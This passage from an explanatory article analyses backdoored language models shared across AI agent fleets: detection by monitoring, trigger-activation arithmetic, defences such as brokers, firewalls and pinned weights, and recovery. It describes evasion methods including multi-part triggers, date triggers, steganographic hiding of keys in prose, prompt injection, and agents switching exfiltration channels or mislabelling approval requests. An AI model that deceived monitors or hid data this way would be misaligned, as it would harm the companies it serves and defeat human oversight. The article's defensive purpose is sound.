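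Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that a backdoored model memorises its poisoned data, on a backdoor of their own. They found only weak evidence of memorisation, but their method strengthened that evidence, so the two approaches may work better together.

### Monitoring what the agents do

If inspection finds nothing, the company can still watch its agents for unusual behaviour. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tests whether a detector trained on one model's agents works on another's. Sanna collected 1,198 records of agents at work, about 200 from each of six commercial and open-weight models, half normal and half malicious. He calculated 51 measures from each record, such as the time between steps, the number of files read and the order of tool calls.

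Sanna trained a separate detector for each of six models, using 160 records from that model, and tested it on 40 held-out records from every model. On average, the detectors were right 92.7 per cent of the time on the model they were trained on, but only 49.2 per cent of the time on the other five, which is about chance.

The study explicitly excludes backdoors in a model's weights, and none of the six models had one. To imitate poisoned training data, Sanna put three to five examples of malicious behaviour in the agent's instructions. In the other attack, he replaced the agent's tools with versions that secretly copied data. He checked that each malicious record differed noticeably from normal ones on at least two measures, which probably made detection easier. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection could make the payload resemble ordinary work.

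The drop to 49.2 per cent may be partly due to the servers. Each model ran on a different provider's equipment, and measures of timing varied most between models. Sanna acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of the models from those of hardware and network delays.

These results suggest that a company with one model could monitor its fleet more easily, because it would need only one standard of normal behaviour. But the advantage may be small. When Sanna trained one detector on records from all six models, its accuracy was 89.8 per cent. Adding the name of the model that produced each record raised this only to 90.6 per cent, a difference of about two records in the test set. Most of the improvement came from training on every model in use. Sanna recommends 200 records per model, so a fleet with four models would need 800, which is more work but still manageable.

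False alarms would be a much larger burden. Sanna considers a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. His detector would miss seven of those and flag about 703 harmless sessions, so only about one alarm in nine would be real. If the backdoor were dormant, the company would have to investigate about 710 alarms a day, all of them false.

Instances of the same model can also be compared with one another. If three of the hypothetical company's 600 coding agents suddenly start contacting an unknown server, they stand out from the other 597. But if a date trigger activates the backdoor in nearly all 600, the few that still behave normally look like the exceptions. The company would then have to compare the agents with their own past behaviour.

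### Does a larger fleet expose the backdoor sooner?

A large fleet handles far more varied text than any test suite, so it may encounter the trigger by accident before the attacker uses it. Let $q$ be the chance that one call contains the trigger accidentally and activates the backdoor. If $N$ agents each make $c$ calls a day, the chance of at least one activation within $t$ days is

$$1-(1-q)^{Nct}\approx1-e^{-qNct}.$$

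This reaches 50 per cent when

$$t_{50}=\frac{\ln 2}{qNc}.$$

The table assumes that $q$ is one in a billion and that each agent makes 1,000 calls a day.

| Agents | Calls per day | Time until a 50 per cent chance of accidental activation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | About 190 years |
| 1,000 | 1 million | About 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 10 million | About 69 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | About 17 hours |

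If an attacker waited 30 days before using the trigger, the risk of an accidental activation would be 26 per cent in a fleet of 10,000 agents and 0.03 per cent in a fleet of ten.

The one-in-a-billion rate is an assumption. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested each fixed-sentence model on only 57 prompts without the trigger, far too few to measure such a rare event. Their experiments suggest that accidental activation may be easier than an attacker intends. The main trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, was five tokens long. In the smallest model, just one of those tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models often responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses.

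An accidental activation helps the company only if somebody notices it. If $v$ is the chance that somebody does, the waiting time for a noticed activation is $\ln 2/(qvNc)$. When $v$ is 1 per cent, the wait for 10,000 agents grows from 69 days to 19 years. People would probably notice a deleted archive, but an agent that finishes its task and makes one extra web request could easily go unnoticed. The accident may also do damage, so the first warning could be a stolen password or a lost repository.

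One strange command can look like an ordinary mistake, but a second identical one suggests a common cause. Suppose 100 organisations each run 100 agents on the same model, and investigators recognise the backdoor only after seeing two activations. If the organisations pool their logs, they have a 50 per cent chance of seeing two within 168 days. If each organisation looks only at its own logs, the chance that at least one of them sees two in that time is about 1.4 per cent. Running more copies therefore helps detection much more when someone can compare records from all of them. A provider that runs a model for many customers could make that comparison if its privacy commitments allowed it to examine their logs.

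Attackers can respond by choosing rarer triggers. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that spreads several trigger tokens across different parts of the prompt and activates only when all are present, which sharply reduces accidental activations. If a trigger has three parts that each occur independently in one call out of 10,000, all three appear together in one call out of $10^{12}$. A fleet of 10,000 agents would then take about 190 years to reach a 50 per cent chance of an accidental activation, the same time as ten agents with the original trigger.

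The formula also treats every call as a new, independent chance to meet the trigger. Agents that do similar jobs read much of the same material, so going from 10 agents to 10,000 may multiply the number of different inputs by far less than 1,000. The formula doesn't fit a date trigger at all, because no number of calls will reveal the backdoor before that date unless someone tests a future date.

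### One discovery can protect every user

An attacker has to plant a backdoor in a shared model only once, but defenders can also concentrate their audits on that one model. If the invented company ran 1,000 unrelated models and had 1,000 hours for audits, it could spend an hour on each. With one model, it could spend all 1,000 hours on the same weights, and the result would apply to every instance.

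Users in different organisations could improve the odds further. If 50 organisations each audited the model and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the backdoor, the chance of at least one success would be $1-0.95^{50}\approx92$ per cent. This calculation requires the audits to use different methods. If all 50 ran the same scanner with the same settings, a backdoor that one scan missed would probably go undetected in the others too. Each organisation also has a reason to leave the work to the other 49, and a discovery helps the others only if the finder shares it.

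When a backdoor is first noticed, an investigator might know its payload, such as the command the agent ran, but not which part of a long context triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, from the payload. They succeeded with simple experimental backdoors but failed in more realistic models. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training that enables a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which might eventually help.

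Detection is much easier once somebody knows the trigger, because other users can search their logs for it and test any derivative they run. If the backdoor activates in 94 per cent of attempts, one or two attempts are usually enough. If it has weakened to 8 per cent, 36 independent attempts give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A known trigger also helps researchers study the mechanism. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained tools to pick out internal features in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, where the payload was a harmless change of language. Some of these features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not always control the response, so they may be no use for switching the backdoor off.

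Publishing the trigger would give it to anyone who wanted to activate the backdoor in fleets still using the model. The finder could first publish the hash of the compromised file, so that users could recognise the file without learning the trigger. People running derivatives of the model would need another way to check, because their files have different hashes.

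## What limits the damage once a compromised model is running?

No scan can rule out a backdoor, so a company has to plan for its agents acting on one. It can limit what they can reach and prepare to replace the model quickly. To check whether a set of defences covers every route to a fleet, Matsuoka uses the minimal cut set, an idea from reliability engineering. This is a group of conditions that makes the disaster impossible if defenders block all of them, but leaves a route open if they miss any one.

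### Which defences close every route

In Matsuoka's example, an organisation's agents could all share a popular adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. The adapter contains a dormant rule to delete every repository, backup and stored file version within reach when a particular combination of subjects comes up. Months later, a routine-looking email about a technical incident contains that combination, and the agents read it automatically.

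Six conditions must hold before this causes lasting damage across the fleet. Somebody has planted the rule ($I$), the rule survives until the attacker needs it ($D$), and the trigger activates it ($T$). The agents have authority to delete things ($A$), the repositories and backups are within the scope of that authority ($W$), and recovery fails ($U$). The attack must also reach enough agents by one of the three routes to a fleet. With $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or", lasting fleet-wide damage requires

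$$I\wedge D\wedge T\wedge A\wedge W\wedge U\wedge\bigl[(R_I\wedge R_T)\vee(R_S\wedge R_T)\vee R_P\bigr].$$

$R_I$ means that a poisoned release reaches enough agents. $R_S$ means that someone plants the rule in enough agents' memory or configuration after installation. $R_T$ means that a broadcast trigger reaches enough agents, and $R_P$ means that the agents pass the attack to one another.

If the company inspects every release and rejects the adapter, the attacker can still write the same rule into the agents' shared memory and send the same email. If the company also protects the memory, a single agent that picks up the rule from a web page could still pass it to the others.

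| What the company blocks | Poisoned release | Later seeding | Peer spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned releases only | Closed | Open | Open |
| Trigger broadcasts only | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Trigger broadcasts and peer spread | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Poisoned releases, seeding and peer spread | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Authority to act | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Denying agents the authority to carry out the deletion blocks all three routes, because each route needs an agent that can do it. Blocking any of the other five shared conditions would also work in principle, but the company can make a backup physically unreachable without having to find every hidden rule or trigger, which it can't be sure of doing.

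Protected backups keep deletions from becoming permanent losses but, unlike the other defences, don't prevent the first deletions. They also don't help against theft, because restoring a database doesn't take the stolen copy away from the thief.

Matsuoka's formula also treats each defence as either complete or absent. Suppose 564 agents attempt the payload and a permission check has an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt. About six would succeed. The formula would still count the route as open, although the company would be far better off than with no check. If the check has a flaw that the payload can exploit, all 564 attempts succeed, because the agents share the check as well as the model.

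### The same model in four settings

Matsuoka applies this analysis to four ways of deploying agents.

| Deployment | Conditions he assumes | Routes still open | Worst remaining result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No tools, credentials or independent network access | None that leads to an action | Misleading text, or a secret that a user passes on |
| Isolated tool agent | A sandbox, fixed startup files, no messages to other agents, no outbound connection, a snapshot to restore | Local activation only | Destruction of a disposable workspace |
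| Networked fleet | Shared memory, messaging, broad tools, common credentials, no independent recovery | All three | Simultaneous destruction and reinfection |
| Hardened fleet | Signed releases, controlled memory writes, filtered messages, narrow permissions, unchangeable backups, outside logs | None | Isolated failures |

The hardened fleet does well here because Matsuoka assumes that its controls work. He ran no attack experiments, so the table shows only what follows from his assumptions and doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed. He proposes testing the result by making one barrier absolute, such as an unreachable backup, and having skilled attackers try to get around it by combining the remaining tools.

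Isolating agents from one another offers less protection against a backdoor triggered by a date. Isolation keeps a malicious email from reaching all 1,000 agents, but each agent's harness may supply the date on its own. If the backdoor is in the shared weights, all 1,000 agents could wreck their workspaces on the same morning. The company would then depend on its snapshots, and on having enough staff and computing capacity to restore every workspace at once.

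### Permissions and credentials

A permission limits a backdoored model only if something outside the model enforces it. A line in the system prompt that forbids deletion works only if the model obeys it, and the trigger may have just made the model stop obeying. Matsuoka recommends a broker, a separate program that treats every tool call as an untrusted proposal and checks it against fixed rules.

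A sandbox stopped *AgentWorm*, while the most specific warning in the prompt only lowered the worm's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent. Yet none of the 82 public configurations that the worm's researchers could examine had the sandbox turned on. In the real attack on Hugging Face in July, the agents obtained write access to some of the company's code and tried to make its automatic build system run their commands, but execution policies blocked the attempt.

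Strict enforcement makes agents somewhat less useful. CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text from deciding which actions an agent takes, completed 67 per cent of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantee in force. Someone also has to write the rules, and the broker must cover every way an agent can act, including background scripts and automatic retries. Even a perfect broker allows the actions an agent needs for its job, so if the company's coding agents may change code, a backdoored one can insert a subtle flaw.

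Narrowing permissions helps most with the few agents that can do the most harm. In the earlier example, 20 coding agents accounted for 2,000 of the fleet's 3,180 units of potential harm. Giving them the same permissions as the other 580 would reduce the total to 1,200 units without changing the model.

A broker should also count actions across the whole fleet. If each agent may delete five files an hour, 564 activated agents can delete 2,820 files in an hour without any of them exceeding its limit. A fleet-wide cap of 100 deletions an hour would stop them much sooner, but one faulty agent could use up the allowance and delay the other agents' work.

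Separate credentials let a company tell its agents apart. Nguyen and colleagues describe 20 agents that share one database password, so the database log can't show which of them asked for the salary records. The company also can't cut off one agent without cutting off the other 19. With separate passwords, an investigator could see whether one agent misbehaved or all 20 did in the same minute.

But separate credentials only limit what each copy can do on its own. Suppose each of the 600 coding agents can write to just one repository, and each has a different one. An intruder who steals one agent's password can damage one repository, but a trigger that activates every agent can damage all 600. The company therefore needs at least one copy of its work that no agent's credentials can change. A supervising agent can also pass its own access to the agents it directs, which Nguyen and colleagues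 list as a separate risk.

### Outbound connections

Several payloads that researchers have tested download a script from the attacker's server or send secrets to it. A firewall that allows connections only to approved destinations can stop both, whatever triggered them. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends restricting outbound traffic, keeping permissions narrow, and sandboxing code that agents write. None of this stops a payload that needs no connection, such as one that deletes local files.

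A compromised agent can also send stolen data through approved destinations. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents used paste sites, file-sharing services and data sets they had created, and switched to another channel when one failed. A company whose agents need a public registry for their work can't block it completely. Matsuoka proposes that no single agent run should be able to both read secrets freely and send data anywhere.

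A person may check a model's text and still miss a secret hidden in it. In an experiment called TrojanStego, researchers trained models to hide 32 bits in ordinary-looking prose. A receiver who knew the method recovered them with 87 per cent accuracy, and with more than 97 per cent after comparing three outputs. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take at least eight such messages. One assistant might need a day to send eight, but 300 email agents could do it in minutes.

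A company's own firewall may not stop a hosted agent from leaking data, because the agent runs on the provider's servers. In the ShadowLeak demonstration of 2025, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send inbox data to an outside address. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so it might never have appeared in the victim company's network logs. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, which involved prompt injection rather than a backdoor. But a backdoored hosted agent could also send data out from the provider's servers, and only the provider could block it.

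### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve deletions and permission changes can stop a payload that every automatic check has missed. This works for a small number of requests. If 1,000 agents each ask for approval five times a day and each request takes a minute to read, the company needs about 83 hours of review a day, or more than ten people working full time. If only one in a hundred of those requests is serious enough to need human review, the work takes 50 minutes a day.

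Nguyen and colleagues argue that teams of agents make approval fatigue worse, because one task for five agents can produce five requests. Reviewers get used to clicking "Approve All", and an attacker can time a dangerous request for a busy period. An agent could also label a direct change to the production database "Update customer record", so reviewers should see the exact command rather than the agent's description.

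Time limits on approval create another weakness. If the system approves requests automatically after two hours without an answer, a request that arrives on Friday evening will run before anyone returns on Monday. Refusing unanswered requests by default would prevent this but delay some work. This reasoning is based on how approval systems are designed, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how often reviewers make such mistakes with a backdoored fleet.

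Reviewers might catch a mass activation more easily than a single one. One request to delete an archive can look plausible, but 564 similar requests within ten minutes would be hard to miss. If each agent's payload ran after a random number of days, each reviewer would again see only an occasional plausible request.

### Pinned weights and staged rollout

A company can pin a model by recording its hash and refusing to run any file with a different one. Without a pin, servers that request the "latest" version may load different files on different days. Nguyen and colleagues describe this problem for container images, the packages companies use to deploy software. They also describe ten agents that share one writable model folder, where one compromised agent could replace the model for all ten. Giving the agents read-only access to the weights prevents this.

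Pinning a model to a fixed version keeps out later changes, but it also preserves any backdoor already in that version. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to add a destructive instruction to an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. It never ran because the malicious code had a syntax error, but a customer who had pinned that release would have kept the instruction. Microsoft's planned protections for its Foundry platform include checks on a model's origin and a rule admitting only trusted publishers, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах*. These could also let a poisoned model through if a trusted publisher were compromised.

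In a staged rollout, the company gives a new model to a few agents first and watches them before moving the rest. This works well for finding faults that appear immediately, such as a model that can't use a tool correctly, but much less well for finding a backdoor with a rare trigger. If each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting the trigger on a given day, there is only about a 7 per cent chance that any of ten agents will meet it in a week. With all 1,000 agents running the model, at least one would almost certainly meet it within a week, but by then the rollout would be complete.

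A staged rollout can't reveal a backdoor that is triggered by a date after the rollout ends. ITPro reports Microsoft's example of an agent that runs an attacker's code when 2027 begins. If a company tested that model on ten agents in October 2026 and moved its other 990 in November, it would see no problem at either stage. All 1,000 agents could then run the attacker's code on New Year's Day.

If the company kept some agents on the previous model, those agents would keep working, provided the older version didn't contain the same backdoor. But the company would have to maintain two versions and accept any known faults in the older one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a mix of versions is also harder to test. Ten agents that may each run the old or the new model have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible combinations, and the company will test very few of them.

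### Recovery when every agent has the same model

Once the company suspects a shared backdoor, it should restrict what the agents can do before looking for the cause. Matsuoka would begin by revoking credentials, blocking outbound connections, turning off automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only. The company can do this without knowing the trigger or where the malicious rule is. Revoking access first also limits forgotten instances, as well as scripts that an agent has already started and that might keep running after the agent stops.

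Next, the company stops the instances and preserves evidence. It needs logs from a store that the agents could not alter, and hashes of the weights, harness, plug-ins and memory. If staff delete everything, they may never find out whether the cause was a backdoor in the weights or a prompt injection.

Then the company replaces the weights. If no good substitute exists, it may be tempted to repair them with further training instead. Matsuoka cites a method called targeted latent adversarial training, which improved the removal of backdoors in tests where the trigger was unknown. The method doesn't guarantee that a particular model's backdoor will be removed, and a repair that lowered the activation rate from 94 to 5 per cent would still leave about 50 active agents if the trigger reached all 1,000.

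Replacing a compromised model's weights isn't enough if its agents have been able to edit startup files, because commands they added can still run with the new model. In May 2026, the malware known as Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 software packages and added startup commands to the settings of coding agents and editors. Those commands ran at the start of a session, before the user had asked for anything. No model had a backdoor in that attack, but backdoored agents could add commands in the same way.

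The company therefore has to rebuild memory and configuration as well. Restoring a full backup of last week's memory could bring back a record that a backdoored agent wrote a month ago. Matsuoka recommends reconstructing memory from records whose origin is known, and reinstalling plug-ins and templates from a fixed list. The rebuilt agents must not copy data from agents that staff have not yet cleaned. Staff also need to replace every password the old agents could read, since the payload may have sent copies to the attacker.

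The company's last step before resuming normal work is to test or replace any derivatives it made from the compromised model. It can then restore permissions a few at a time, starting with agents that only read. Recovery works only if the backups have survived, so Matsuoka wants at least one copy kept offline or under separate administration.

### Recalling a hosted model and a downloaded one

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, as quickly as the backdoor could have spread. Customers don't have to find or delete any files. But the provider can't clean their memory stores or reverse what their agents have done.

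The developer of a downloadable model can only remove the file from the registry and warn people. Matsuoka notes that compressed versions, adapters and offline copies may stay in use. If 90 per cent of the 1,000 organisations in the hypothetical supply chain replaced the model within a week, the remaining 100 would still run 100,000 instances of it. If the warning revealed the trigger, or someone worked it out, those instances would be more exposed than before the recall.

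Either way, the company needs something to run in the meantime, or a manager with urgent work may be tempted to keep using a model known to be compromised. A second model from an unrelated source helps only if it works in the company's harnesses. It may format tool calls differently, misread instructions written for the first model or need different safety settings. To find such problems before an emergency, the company could keep 50 of its 1,000 agents on the second model permanently, so that someone notices when an update breaks them.

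Capacity could still run out if many companies switch providers on the same day. Suppose one provider handles 40 per cent of all requests and two others handle 30 per cent each. If the first withdrew its model and its customers split equally between the other two, each would have to handle 50 per cent, two-thirds more than usual. A company should therefore decide in advance which agents it would restart first.

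### What current guidance asks for

Much of the published advice covers the controls discussed above. Microsoft also recommends human approval for high-impact tool calls. But a company could apply all of this advice to each agent separately and still have no limit on total deletions across the fleet. Matsuoka's list of 17 controls is broader and includes replacing the model if necessary, but not keeping a tested substitute ready.

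NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. Its 2026 request for information, which Nguyen and colleagues answered, gathers views and imposes no duties. NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework and catalogue of attacks on machine learning cover AI systems in general.

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against their list of 193 threats. The Agentic Security Initiative from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, came first with 65.3 per cent coverage. It also came first for system design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office led for development and operation. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

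OWASP's coverage score of 65.3 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues used a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. If the scale runs from 1 to 3 and coverage is the average score divided by 3, as the published figures suggest, OWASP averaged about 1.96, and a framework that addressed none of the threats would still get 33 per cent. They also state that no framework covers the majority of any category, but that can't be true by the same measure, because an overall average of 65 per cent requires at least one category to reach 65 per cent.

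These scores reflect one group's judgement of documents against a list that it produced with the help of a generative model. The weakest category, non-determinism, averaged 1.231 across all 16 frameworks. It includes many ordinary reliability problems that a security framework might reasonably leave out, such as changes in a speech model's transcriptions after an update. A company therefore can't tell from a framework's overall score how well the framework would handle a backdoor shared by the whole fleet.

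The company would learn more by testing its own controls. *SoK* reviews 197 works on multi-agent security and concludes that security depends partly on whether evaluations check the effect on the whole system. Matsuoka distinguishes four results a test can record: the agent recognised the attack, the agent refused, an outside control blocked the action, or the system recovered without loss. Only the last two are reliable when the model is compromised. The company could run a drill in which a harmless stand-in for the model makes all 1,000 agents try to delete a dummy file at the same moment. It would count how many attempts got past the broker and measure how long staff took to revoke every credential and start the second model.
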